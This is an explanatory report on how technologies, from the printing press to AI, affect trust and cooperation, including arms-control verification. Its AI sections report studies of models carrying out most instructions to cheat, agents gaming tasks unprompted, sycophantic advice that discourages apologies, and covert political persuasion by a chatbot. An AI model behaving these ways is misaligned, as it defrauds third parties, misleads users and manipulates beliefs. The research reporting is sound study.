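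Others in the first group reported their own use. Those who said they had used the AI every time lost 32% of their bonus, and those who said they had never used it lost 11.5%. A person who had used it every time could therefore save about 21 pence by lying. Niszczota and Grützner conclude that people lose out whether they admit using AI or deny it, because even a claim of unaided work attracts suspicion. The evidence for this suspicion is much weaker than the evidence that people are penalised for admitting use, as it rests on the difference between 11.5% and the 9.7% that people lost when others could see they hadn't used AI.

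Counting emojis is also a task where using AI looks much like skipping the work. The penalty for using AI may be smaller where it improves the result. The penalty may also shrink as AI use spreads, since participants who used AI regularly were less inclined to punish heavy use.

Disclosure can also help cooperation if it tells people what goal an AI has been given. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, set up markets in which customers couldn't judge what service they needed, as often happens with car repairs. When experts weren't liable for bad service, customers were generally less willing to go to an AI expert than to a human one. In one version, human experts could hand their decisions to a language model and choose its goal, and customers could see the goal. Many experts chose one that put the total benefit above their own profit. These experts won customers from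 the selfish ones, and the market did better than one with only humans. The improvement disappeared when customers couldn't see the goal.

A visible goal can therefore act as a commitment, which a human expert's promise to be fair usually can't. But this only works if the customer can be sure the model has that goal. Erlei guaranteed this in the experiment, but in a real market somebody would have to check it.

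### Cheating through a machine

People who want to cheat can gain some *moral distance* from the act by having someone or something else do it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. Some test what people ask a machine to do, and others test whether the machine does it. The two sets of results have different causes, though they are easy to confuse.

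Köbis and colleagues used a die-rolling task to study what people ask machines to do for them. Participants rolled a die in private ten times and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could make more money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them and gave it instructions in one of three ways.

| How participants reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
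|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

These figures come from an experiment with 597 people, and a second one with 801 people gave very similar results. A participant who turns the dial towards profit never has to tell the machine "report a six when I roll a two" and can leave the details to it, which makes it easier to cheat without feeling dishonest. Only one of the dial's seven settings was for accuracy alone, so some people may have chosen a middle setting as a harmless compromise. But the main pattern also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

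Being able to give vague instructions seems to affect how much people cheat more than whether they instruct a machine or a human. When 390 people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they didn't clearly ask for more of it from a machine than from a human. In a similar experiment on tax, where the money went to the Red Cross, people wanted a machine to declare slightly less of their income (83%) than a human (85%). Managers have always been able to set a sales target and avoid asking how their staff met it. AI lets many more people give orders like that.

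Humans and machines differed much more in how often they obeyed. Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to four AI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) and to human agents, who earned more if they followed them. Across the die and tax experiments, the humans carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, and the models carried out roughly 60% to 95%.

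This matters even if AI makes nobody less honest. An accountant who refuses to falsify a tax return protects people who will never hear about it. A client who replaces the accountant with an obedient model removes that protection and no longer has to find or pay a willing accomplice. This increases the temptation in the basic condition, because the client keeps more of the proceeds.

Warning the models against cheating helped. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions. It worked better than a general reminder about honesty, but developers can write such bans only for the kinds of cheating they anticipate. It is somewhat reassuring that, after both doing the task and delegating it, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future.

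The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may respond differently to dishonest orders. Recent tests have instead measured how often AI agents cheat without being ordered to. Of the nine agents in *CheatBench* (2026), Grok 4.7 cheated most, at 77.9% overall, and Claude Opus 5.5 least, at 11.2%. Telling the agents not to cheat reduced these rates but didn't reliably prevent cheating. In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers 44 model versions on coding tasks, GPT-5.5 cheated in every trial and Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

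Those tests involve gaming a task, which is different from defrauding a trading partner. But they suggest that Rose's agent could cheat Bill even if she gave it an honest goal. They also suggest that Bill would learn more from knowing which model she uses than from knowing only that she uses one.

### Advice that takes the user's side

People can also ask an AI for advice before making their own decisions, but such advice tends to be flattering. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and found that they approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged all these posters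 to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own life with an AI that either took their side or disapproved. Those who received approval felt 25% more in the right than the others and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict, and approval reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 21% and 28%. When participants wrote a letter to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

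Apologies matter for cooperation because even honest partners make mistakes. Suppose Bill and Rose have a one in ten chance each month of a quarrel that ends their swaps unless whoever caused it apologises. If that person apologises 75% of the time, the swaps last 40 months on average, compared with 20 months if they apologise 50% of the time. This is probably too pessimistic as a forecast, because writing a letter for a researcher isn't the same as sending one. Some of the participants who discussed real conflicts may also have been right not to apologise.

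In one of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some people that the reply came from a human and others that it came from an AI, and this made no significant difference to their willingness to repair the relationship. A friend who always takes your side could do the same damage. But the models flattered more than people did. They are also available at any hour and, unlike a mediator, usually hear only one side of the story. Participants rated the flattering replies as better and were 13% more likely to say they would come back, so a company that made its model more candid might lose users.

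These experiments are limited because they compare approval only with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because people often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared flattery with neutral advice in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, flattery didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Some of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from the disapproving AI prompting apologies that people wouldn't otherwise have made, in which case a frank chatbot could help people make up.

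### From the laboratory to lasting relationships

Taken together, studies of cooperation between people and machines don't point in one direction. Yasseri and colleagues conclude in their review that AI "neither consistently erodes nor consistently strengthens cooperation". They find that people often cooperate less with a partner they know is artificial, but they also describe experiments in which delegating to artificial agents made people more generous, and others in which rewards and punishments reduced the bias against machine partners. (Two of the three reviewers, Yasseri and Mutzner, also worked on both the bargaining and the public goods experiments.)

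*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) covers 162 studies that compared how people treat human and artificial partners who perform equally well. People behaved less generously towards the artificial partners and felt less moral concern for them, but trusted them about as much as the human ones. This fits with the players who sent less money back to ChatGPT when they had nothing to fear from it. The reviewers searched for studies in February 2024, so their results mostly concern older systems than today's chatbots.

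The dishonesty experiments are probably the best predictors of behaviour outside the laboratory. Köbis and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people who cheat in die-rolling tasks are also more likely to dodge fares and deceive customers. But nobody in these tasks can catch the cheat and stop dealing with them. In a lasting relationship, Bill can hold Rose responsible for what her AI does. If he does, she has as much to lose as if she had cheated him herself. Moral distance weakens her conscience but not that incentive. It should therefore do most harm where people rely on conscience because detection is unlikely, such as in one-off dealings with strangers.

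The reactions to a partner's AI are harder to extrapolate. Dvorak and colleagues' players met each partner once and learned nothing about how ChatGPT behaved, so experience might have reassured them. Godazgar and colleagues kept the same groups together for ten rounds and saw no clear change in the gap, though their players could communicate only through offers. They also cite other experiments in which the gap was smaller or undetectable when artificial agents acted fairly. A firm that has dealt with a supplier's AI for years has far more evidence than players get in ten rounds, and it can also complain to the supplier.

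At least one study of AI advice has followed people over time. Ibrahim and colleagues tracked 1,364 Americans for three weeks, most of whom discussed personal matters with an AI every other day. By the end, those with a flattering AI were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral AI, but they didn't spend less time with other people. Three weeks is too short to tell whether that small difference in satisfaction would fade or whether people would eventually withdraw from their friends.

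## Shared facts and trust between groups: print, radio, mobile internet and AI

Bill and Rose have mostly had to worry about each other. Groups have the further problem that punishing a cheat often takes several people, and none of them wants to be the only one who tries.

Suppose ten people buy caps from the same dealer, who promised strong stitching but has started sending caps that fall apart. If at least six customers refuse to buy more, he has to compensate everyone who refused, and each of them gains 1. If fewer refuse, he ignores them, and each refuser goes without a cap and loses 2. A customer should therefore refuse only if they think it at least two-thirds likely that at least five others will too.

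All ten caps fall apart, so every customer knows the dealer is cheating. But each has seen only their own cap and thinks the others may be satisfied, so nobody refuses. Then, at a fair where all ten are present, Rose holds up her cap and pulls it apart. The customers already knew about the cheating, but now it is *common knowledge*: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Each now has much more reason to expect the others to refuse.

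Private messages don't work as well. If Bill writes to Rose about his cap, he can't be sure she got the letter, and if she replies, she can't be sure he got the reply. In practice, people can act without certainty at every level if they have enough confidence, which in this example is two-thirds.

The group also has to agree on what counts as a breach. Suppose the dealer promised only "good caps", and five customers think a loose thread breaks the promise while five don't. He can keep sending caps with loose threads, because he will never face six refusals. A published standard would solve this even if some customers would prefer a stricter one. It would be a *focal point*, an answer people settle on because each expects the others to.

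A group can fail because its members believe something false or because they don't know what the others believe. Ten customers who wrongly think a dealer is cheating, and know that the others think so too, can ruin him together. If the dealer really is cheating and all ten know it, but each thinks no one else does, they will do nothing. Fact-checking could help the first group but not the second, whose members are already right about the dealer.

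### The printing press

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz around 1450. Scribes' copies of a text often differed, but a printer could make hundreds of nearly identical ones, so a reader could expect strangers in other towns to have read the same words. When Martin Luther attacked the Church's sale of indulgences in 1517, printers issued hundreds of editions of his writings within a few years. A townsman who rejected the Church's authority risked punishment as a heretic, but the risk was much smaller if he knew that half the town had read the same pamphlet.

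In *Printing and Protestants* (2014), the economist Jared Rubin estimated that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Cities with presses may have differed in other ways, so Rubin used distance from Mainz to predict which cities got one, since printers had spread outwards from there. The estimate assumes that distance from Mainz didn't affect religion in some other way. Most Germans couldn't read, so preachers and people who read aloud must have done much to spread Protestant ideas. Presses had been running for about sixty years before Luther's protest, which suggests that printing helped the Reformation spread but didn't start it.

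Print probably made cooperation easier within each religious camp and harder between them. France's wars of religion lasted from 1562 to 1598, and the Thirty Years' War devastated central Europe from 1618 to 1648. It is much harder to say how far print contributed to these wars, because Rubin's estimate is about conversion, and a city could become Protestant without fighting anyone. Rulers also had motives besides religion. In the Thirty Years' War, for example, Catholic France fought on the same side as Protestant Sweden.

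Printing also helped scholars and merchants work together across borders. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that printing let scholars in different countries work from the same tables and maps and correct each other's errors. Adrian Johns objected in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were often pirated or full of mistakes. He argued that readers came to trust them only because printers, booksellers and learned societies worked to make them reliable. If Johns is right, these shared facts came partly from institutions that took generations to build.

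Jeremiah Dittmar estimated in *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011) that cities with presses by the late 1400s grew 60% faster over the next century than similar cities without them. Printers sold merchants arithmetic textbooks and, later, lists of prices, so buyers and sellers in different cities had less to argue about. Dittmar also relied on distance from Mainz, so a flaw in that method would undermine the evidence for both the good and bad effects of printing.

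### Radio in Rwanda

In 1994, Hutu extremists in Rwanda's government organised the murder of at least 500,000 people from the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM, which allies of the extremists had founded the year before, called for the extermination of the Tutsi and presented the killing as self-defence. It also made clear that the authorities wouldn't punish the killers.

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated how much of the violence the station caused in *Propaganda and Conflict*. Rwanda is so hilly that one village could receive the broadcasts while a similar village nearby couldn't. He compared each village's radio coverage with the number of people prosecuted there for taking part in the violence. About 509,000 people were prosecuted in total. When coverage was one standard deviation higher, about 12% to 13% more people took part. He attributes around 51,000 participants, or 10%, to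 the station. Reception of another station, which didn't call for genocide, had no such effect.

Many of those 51,000 people lived in places that the signal didn't reach. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes the participation of 6,000 members of organised militias to reception in their own village, and that of another 16,000 to reception in neighbouring villages. This suggests that listeners recruited other people in person.

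In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus had already challenged the popular belief that radio drove the genocide. He points out that most of the killing took place in April, while most of the worst broadcasts on record date from mid-May or later. He also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed. Of those who answered a question about radio, about 85% said it hadn't led them to take part, and nobody named it as their main reason. Most had joined after somebody approached them face to face. Straus accepts that prisoners may lie, and he still thinks radio had a "marginal but real" effect, partly by helping local leaders coordinate.

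Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, points out that being able to receive a station isn't the same as listening to it. According to Yanagizawa-Drott's data, only about 20% of Rwandans could receive RTLM at home, but 34% of households owned a radio. People may have carried radios to hillside fields where the signal was better. One militia member listened on the roof of his shop in the mornings, then told his neighbours what he had heard.

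Errors like these usually make an estimated effect too small, so they aren't a strong reason to think the true effect was below 10%. Danning's other finding is more damaging, because when he removed radio reception from Yanagizawa-Drott's model, it predicted participation just as well in villages that weren't used to fit it. He also cites a study by Nyseth Brehm that used the same data for larger districts and found no significant link between radio coverage and killing.

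The survey and the village comparison don't necessarily conflict. A man recruited by his neighbour could truthfully say that radio hadn't led him to take part, even if the neighbour had acted on a broadcast. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* adds that comparing villages can't refute Straus's main argument that the broadcasts mattered only because of the violence already under way. Rwanda was in a civil war, and its president had just been assassinated.

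The station could have increased the violence by changing what people believed about Tutsis or by changing what they expected other Hutus to do. Yanagizawa-Drott's 2012 version of *Propaganda and Conflict* models the second possibility, in which a broadcast increases participation by helping people coordinate. A man who heard that the authorities approved of attacks also knew that his neighbours had heard it. This common knowledge helped the killers cooperate and made it far more dangerous for a Tutsi family to trust its neighbours.

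### Mobile internet and deserved distrust

New media can also reduce trust by spreading the truth, not only by spreading falsehoods as RTLM did. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019) combined surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries with maps of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for ordinary browsing and video. Between 2008 and 2017, 39% of the population of an average region gained access to 3G. The paper estimates that this increase in access reduced confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%, and raised the share of people who thought the government was corrupt by 1.4 points, from 77%.

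To check that 3G caused the fall in confidence in government, the researchers compared regions of the same country that got 3G at different times. Confidence didn't fall before the network arrived. They got similar results when they used the frequency of lightning, which makes networks more expensive to maintain, to predict where 3G would spread slowly. Confidence in the local police, whose work people can judge without the internet, didn't change.

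The effect appeared only where governments didn't censor the internet, and it was stronger where they controlled the traditional media. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark and Switzerland, 3G increased approval of the government. Real corruption scandals raised perceptions of corruption more in regions with 3G than in those without it. These results are what one would expect if people were learning how honest their governments were.

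False stories may have contributed too. Guriev and colleagues had no data to test this systematically, but they describe how Jair Bolsonaro's 2018 presidential campaign in Brazil spread false stories through WhatsApp. In Europe, the spread of 3G cut the ruling party's vote share by 4.7 points and helped populist parties but not other opposition parties. Better information about corruption can't fully explain this difference, because it should have helped honest opponents of every kind.

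Trusting people less is therefore different from being worse at judging whom to trust. Suppose Rose can deal with ten traders, six honest and four dishonest. She gains 2 from each honest trader she deals with and loses 3 from each dishonest one.

| Whom Rose trusts | Honest traders trusted | Dishonest traders trusted | Her total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| The right six | 6 | 0 | 12 |
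| Six, half of them wrongly | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She is less trusting in the second row than in the first, but better off. In the third row she is worse off than in the second, but a survey that asked how many traders she trusts would give the same result for both. Part of the fall in confidence that Guriev and colleagues measured looks like a move from the first row towards the second. Voters who stop trusting a corrupt government may cooperate less with it, for example by evading taxes, but they are also better placed to replace it.

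### Broadband and civic groups in Britain

The internet can also weaken ties between people by taking up their time, without changing what they believe. In *Broadband Internet and Social Capital*, Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues (2021) studied this in Britain, where most broadband ran over copper telephone wires. The signal weakens with distance, so people near the local telephone exchange got faster connections. Engineers had chosen the exchange sites in the 1930s for voice calls, for which distance hardly mattered.

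Geraci and colleagues used surveys that followed households before and after broadband became common in 2005. Living 1.8 kilometres closer to the telephone exchange made people 4.7% less likely to take part in civic organisations. The fall was 5.1% for political parties, trade unions and professional organisations combined, and 7.8% for a group that included voluntary, environmental and scout organisations. Because 28% of people belonged to some organisation, the overall fall was only a little more than one percentage point. People saw their friends as often as before.

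The pattern matters for trust between groups because friends tend to be alike, while a voluntary organisation can bring together people who would otherwise never meet. People at its meetings can also see how the others react to news, which someone reading the same news at home can't.

One reason for caution is that each extra kilometre from the exchange reduced the share of homes with broadband by only about half a percentage point, so most of the effect would have to come from faster connections rather than from more people getting connected. That is possible, though Geraci and colleagues warn that many people didn't know whether their connection counted as broadband. They also cite a study by Bauernschuster and others, which used a similar accident of old wiring in East Germany and found no significant effect on social capital. They suggest the results differ because Germans used the internet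 more for community affairs, while Britons used it more for shopping and entertainment.

### How persuasive AI is

AI can argue with each person separately, so it may be better than a broadcaster at changing beliefs. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, rating their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after. Compared with a control group, opinions moved by 8.3 points when the researchers told the models simply to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when they told the models to concentrate on facts and evidence. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people kept roughly 40% of the change.

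In these experiments, giving the models personal information about the individual made them less than half a point more persuasive on average. Many people fear this kind of tailored persuasion, but the number of factual claims mattered much more. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A small model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o after the researchers added a system that picked its most persuasive replies, so large companies aren't the only ones who can build persuasive AI.

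AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. Conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Conversations changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, but produced signatures mainly among those who did. Getting supporters to sign is closer to the problem of the ten customers, who already agreed and only needed a reason to act.

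These effects may depend on paying people to sit through a political conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters, who used a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open argument at the end of the study moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no vote, the estimated changes were 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point change was too small to distinguish from zero.

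The chatbot had few opportunities for covert persuasion. It raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it do so, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss the economy. More exposure didn't seem to help. Users whose earlier conversations had offered more openings heard the argument more than twice as often but were no more persuaded. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

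This result is good evidence against the fear that a company could secretly change its users' politics with a few lines of instructions. It is weaker evidence about more determined efforts, because the chatbot raised the subject at most once in a conversation and the researchers hadn't trained it specially to persuade. The study also covered one policy for two months, whereas people may use the same assistant for years. The result is little reassurance if people start the political conversations themselves.

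Persuasion can also make beliefs more accurate. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. If AI moves people towards the truth as easily as away from it, its effect on shared facts depends mostly on who instructs it and whether its claims are true.

### Not knowing what others think

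None of these experiments measured what people think others believe, and AI may do more damage there. People judge what others think partly from petitions, comments and posts, all of which are now easy to mass-produce.

People could fake public comments on a large scale before language models existed. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal rules about how internet providers treat websites. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million in support of the rules, and a campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted 8.5 million against them. Many of the fake comments reused the same text, which helped investigators spot them, but a language model can word each one differently.

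Suppose the ten customers have an online message board, and eight posts say "I'm refusing to buy". A customer can be 90% sure that enough others will refuse if the posts are real, but only 30% sure if they are fake. If every customer thinks the posts are as likely to be fake as real, each puts the chance at 60%, which is below the two-thirds needed, so nobody refuses. The dealer can therefore keep them buying just by making them doubt the posts, even if every post is real and the customers all know the truth about the caps.

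Chatbots may weaken common knowledge even when they are accurate. People who watch the same broadcast know that others are watching it, but a conversation with a chatbot is private. If a chatbot correctly told all ten customers that the dealer was cheating, none of them would know what it had told the others. The flattery described in the previous section makes this worse, because a chatbot might tell each person in a dispute that they are right. A company could reduce the problem by publishing the answers its chatbot gives to contested questions, but users would still have to know that others had read them.

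### Agreements between states

Governments also need shared facts to make and enforce agreements. In *Information Disorder and Global Politics*, Morse and Pratt (2025) argue that *information disorder* makes this harder. They define it as a media environment where almost anyone can publish, falsehoods spread quickly, and platforms promote sensational and fragmented stories over shared facts. They expect it to damage cooperation between states by weakening the focal points that help states coordinate, reducing the consequences of breaking agreements, and undermining trust in international institutions.

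States need to agree on what a problem is before they can agree on rules about it. Morse and Pratt give the example of climate change. One of the most popular climate stories on social media in 2016, shared more than half a million times, falsely claimed that tens of thousands of scientists had declared global warming a hoax. But Morse and Pratt also note that more Americans now believe there is a scientific consensus on global warming, although Republicans' views have changed less than those of independents. Falsehoods can evidently spread widely while the public as a whole becomes better informed.

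A state that breaks an agreement usually risks damaging its reputation. Morse and Pratt argue that leaders can limit the damage by inventing a pretext and supporting it with false stories or doctored videos. The pretext doesn't have to convince everyone. If six of ten states must join sanctions, a violator only has to make five of them doubt that there was a breach. Such deception should matter less where governments have good intelligence of their own, but democratic leaders may still struggle to impose costly sanctions if their voters don't believe the breach happened.

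Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expect disinformation and AI-generated media to make it harder for rival powers to communicate in a crisis. They treat the quality of information as one of five factors that recur across the ways smaller wars could lead to catastrophe. They judge the direction of these effects qualitatively and don't estimate their size. Morse and Pratt acknowledge that there is much less evidence about how false information affects bargaining between states than about its effect on public opinion.

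Disinformation can damage institutions such as peacekeeping missions, which need local people to accept their help and believe their reports. Morse and Pratt describe false claims that UN peacekeepers were trafficking weapons or supporting terrorists in the Central African Republic, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Villagers who believe such claims may refuse the peacekeepers' protection. But peacekeepers have also committed sexual abuse in the Central African Republic, and villagers who learn of it have good reason to be wary. A mission that blames all distrust on disinformation will miss complaints it should act on.

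## Whether cheating can be detected

If Bill suspects that Rose keeps caps she promised to post, he could ask to search her house. A search would make him much more likely to catch her, but it would also show him where she keeps her savings and which window doesn't lock, so Rose might refuse even if she has never cheated. Governments face the same problem when they negotiate limits on weapons, and how serious it is depends largely on the technology they want to limit.

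A technology can change q, the chance that a victim notices a defection and identifies who committed it. It can make cheating look more or less like permitted behaviour, or make behaviour easier or harder to monitor.

### Telling military from civilian use

Almost all technology is *dual-use*, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two properties determine how much this hinders arms control.

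*Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship because it has heavy guns and armour. But a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and both uses look the same from outside. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to go inside to check which use is taking place.

*Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. The more integrated the technology, the more an inspector would learn beyond whether a country is cheating. An inspector in an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but one checking a drone factory for armed drones could also learn the weak points of other military drones, the trade secrets of commercial ones, and which buildings to bomb in a war.

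| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles in the 1970s: limits without inspections | Warships in the 1920s: limits that spies and newspapers could check |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Spacecraft since 1970: no new limits on weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the *dead zone*, because an agreement there needs inspections that neither side can safely allow. They classified 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Because some changed category over time, this gave 29 cases. Five fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and spacecraft since 1970. Only one of the five led to an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

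That convention has no standing inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and kept making biological weapons. According to the State Department's *Preface* to its records of the Carter years, the United States found out only in 1980 about a 1979 anthrax outbreak at a Soviet weapons factory in Sverdlovsk. Technology is only part of the explanation, since later attempts to add inspections also failed because of disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls, according to War on the Rocks.

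The overall pattern is persuasive, but it is weaker evidence than 29 cases might suggest. More than half of the cases involve technologies that are easy to tell apart and have many uses. Among the six that are hard to tell apart but have few uses, three produced agreements and three didn't. Vaynman and Volpe also had to judge each technology's properties themselves, and they accept that states had other reasons not to want limits on some of them, such as hypersonic vehicles.

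### When inspection is dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put the problem into a model. One state can secretly try to arm, and another watches it. Each attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ, after which everyone knows. If the attempt fails, the watching state detects it with probability τ. When that state relies only on its own spies and satellites, a deal can last if

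δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)] · S ≥ δλ · G − k

Here S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and G is how much better off a cheating state would be if it succeeded than if it got caught. The left-hand side is the largest reward the watching state can offer for compliance, weighted by the chance that a cheating state loses it. The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost.

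Suppose the two states are dividing something worth 100. A conflict would leave the watching state with 60 and the other with 30, so avoiding it saves 10. If the second state arms successfully, a conflict would bring it 80 instead of 30. An attempt costs 1, and δ is 0.99 because the rounds are short. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the watching state has to detect at least 33% of failed attempts. If a new technology lets one in five succeed, it has to detect at least 87%.

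Inspections can raise τ that far, but they may also give the watching state information that would strengthen it in a conflict. If it learns too much, it does better by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this the *transparency–security trade-off*. In the example, inspections can raise the watching state's 60 to at most 66 when one attempt in ten succeeds, but only to 61 when one in five does. Faster arming therefore requires more intrusive inspections, but it also reduces how much inspectors can learn before the deal fails.

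The model implies that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspectors could learn only whether the other side was complying. That depends on a few generous assumptions, including that inspections can be perfect if they are intrusive enough and cost nothing to run. Still, the result means that refusing inspections is weaker evidence of guilt than it seems.

In Iraq, for example, Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though he planned to restart them once sanctions ended. He still obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the office that hid the weapons programmes, because that office also ran his personal security. He had reason to fear for his safety, since the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction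 as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Britain had a milder version of this fear between the world wars. It agreed to limits on large warships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch. But it resisted inspections of its other forces, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

Coe and Vaynman also studied the Cold War, and calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That makes the trade-off important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the money better inspections would have saved.

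### Satellites that could count missiles

In 1964, the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of long-range missiles. It wanted inspections, the Soviet Union refused them, and the talks failed. Eight years later, the two countries agreed to limit these missiles in SALT I without inspections.

Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman's later work with Volpe emphasizes changes in the missiles more. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union launched spacecraft and tested missiles with the same boosters from similar pads. By the end of the decade, it was putting missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used well-known launch sites. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts could easily tell the two apart. Both changes probably mattered, because sharper photographs help little if permitted objects look just like forbidden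 ones.

Satellites also avoided most of the trade-off. Countries could use them without anyone's permission, and they couldn't see inside factories. But they worked only if the other side didn't interfere with them, so the missile treaties prohibited interference. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT*, an advocacy paper from the 1980s, accused Moscow of breaking that rule by jamming American satellites that monitored its missile tests.

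Satellites could lose track of medium-range missiles, which were smaller and rode on launchers that could move at night. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, then realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in America's most secret factories. The 1987 treaty solved this with much narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

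Better sensors make cooperation easier when the banned item is large, slow to build and different from anything permitted, or when people can use a sensor to answer one narrow question. A technology makes cooperation harder when it makes the banned item smaller, faster to build or more like permitted civilian technology. This happened with spacecraft in the same years that missiles became easier to count.

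### Satellites that could be weapons

By 1978, the Soviet Union had a spacecraft that could blow up other satellites. American experts said it had twice destroyed targets in tests, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Talks aim to curb killer satellites*. The United States was behind in this technology but was about to launch the Space Shuttle. In June, the two countries began talks in Helsinki on limiting anti-satellite weapons.

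President Carter wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons that each side could verify. His officials knew this would be extremely difficult, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that they would never use it as a weapon, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check.

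The two sides also disagreed about what the treaty should allow, which better inspections couldn't have settled. By spring 1979, the delegations had started on a joint draft, and the *Telegram From the Department of State* reported progress on which space objects to cover. It suggested that the hardest remaining issue might be "hostile acts". The Soviets wanted an exception that would let either side damage or destroy the other's satellites in response to such acts, and the Americans opposed it. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December ended the talks.

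The Soviet Union proposed a treaty against weapons in space in August 1981, four months after the Shuttle first flew. In a memo for the White House, *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon*, Stearman (1981) wrote that the flight had probably prompted the proposal, since Moscow tended to seek agreements when it saw the United States pulling ahead. The Soviets made further proposals in 1983 and 1984, according to the CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*.

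By 1984, satellites had become much more widely used. Armed forces relied on them for navigation and targeting, and shipping companies and surveyors bought satellite services. That year, the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some systems built for other missions could attack satellites. It added that inspections might reveal too much about American forces and civilian uses of space.

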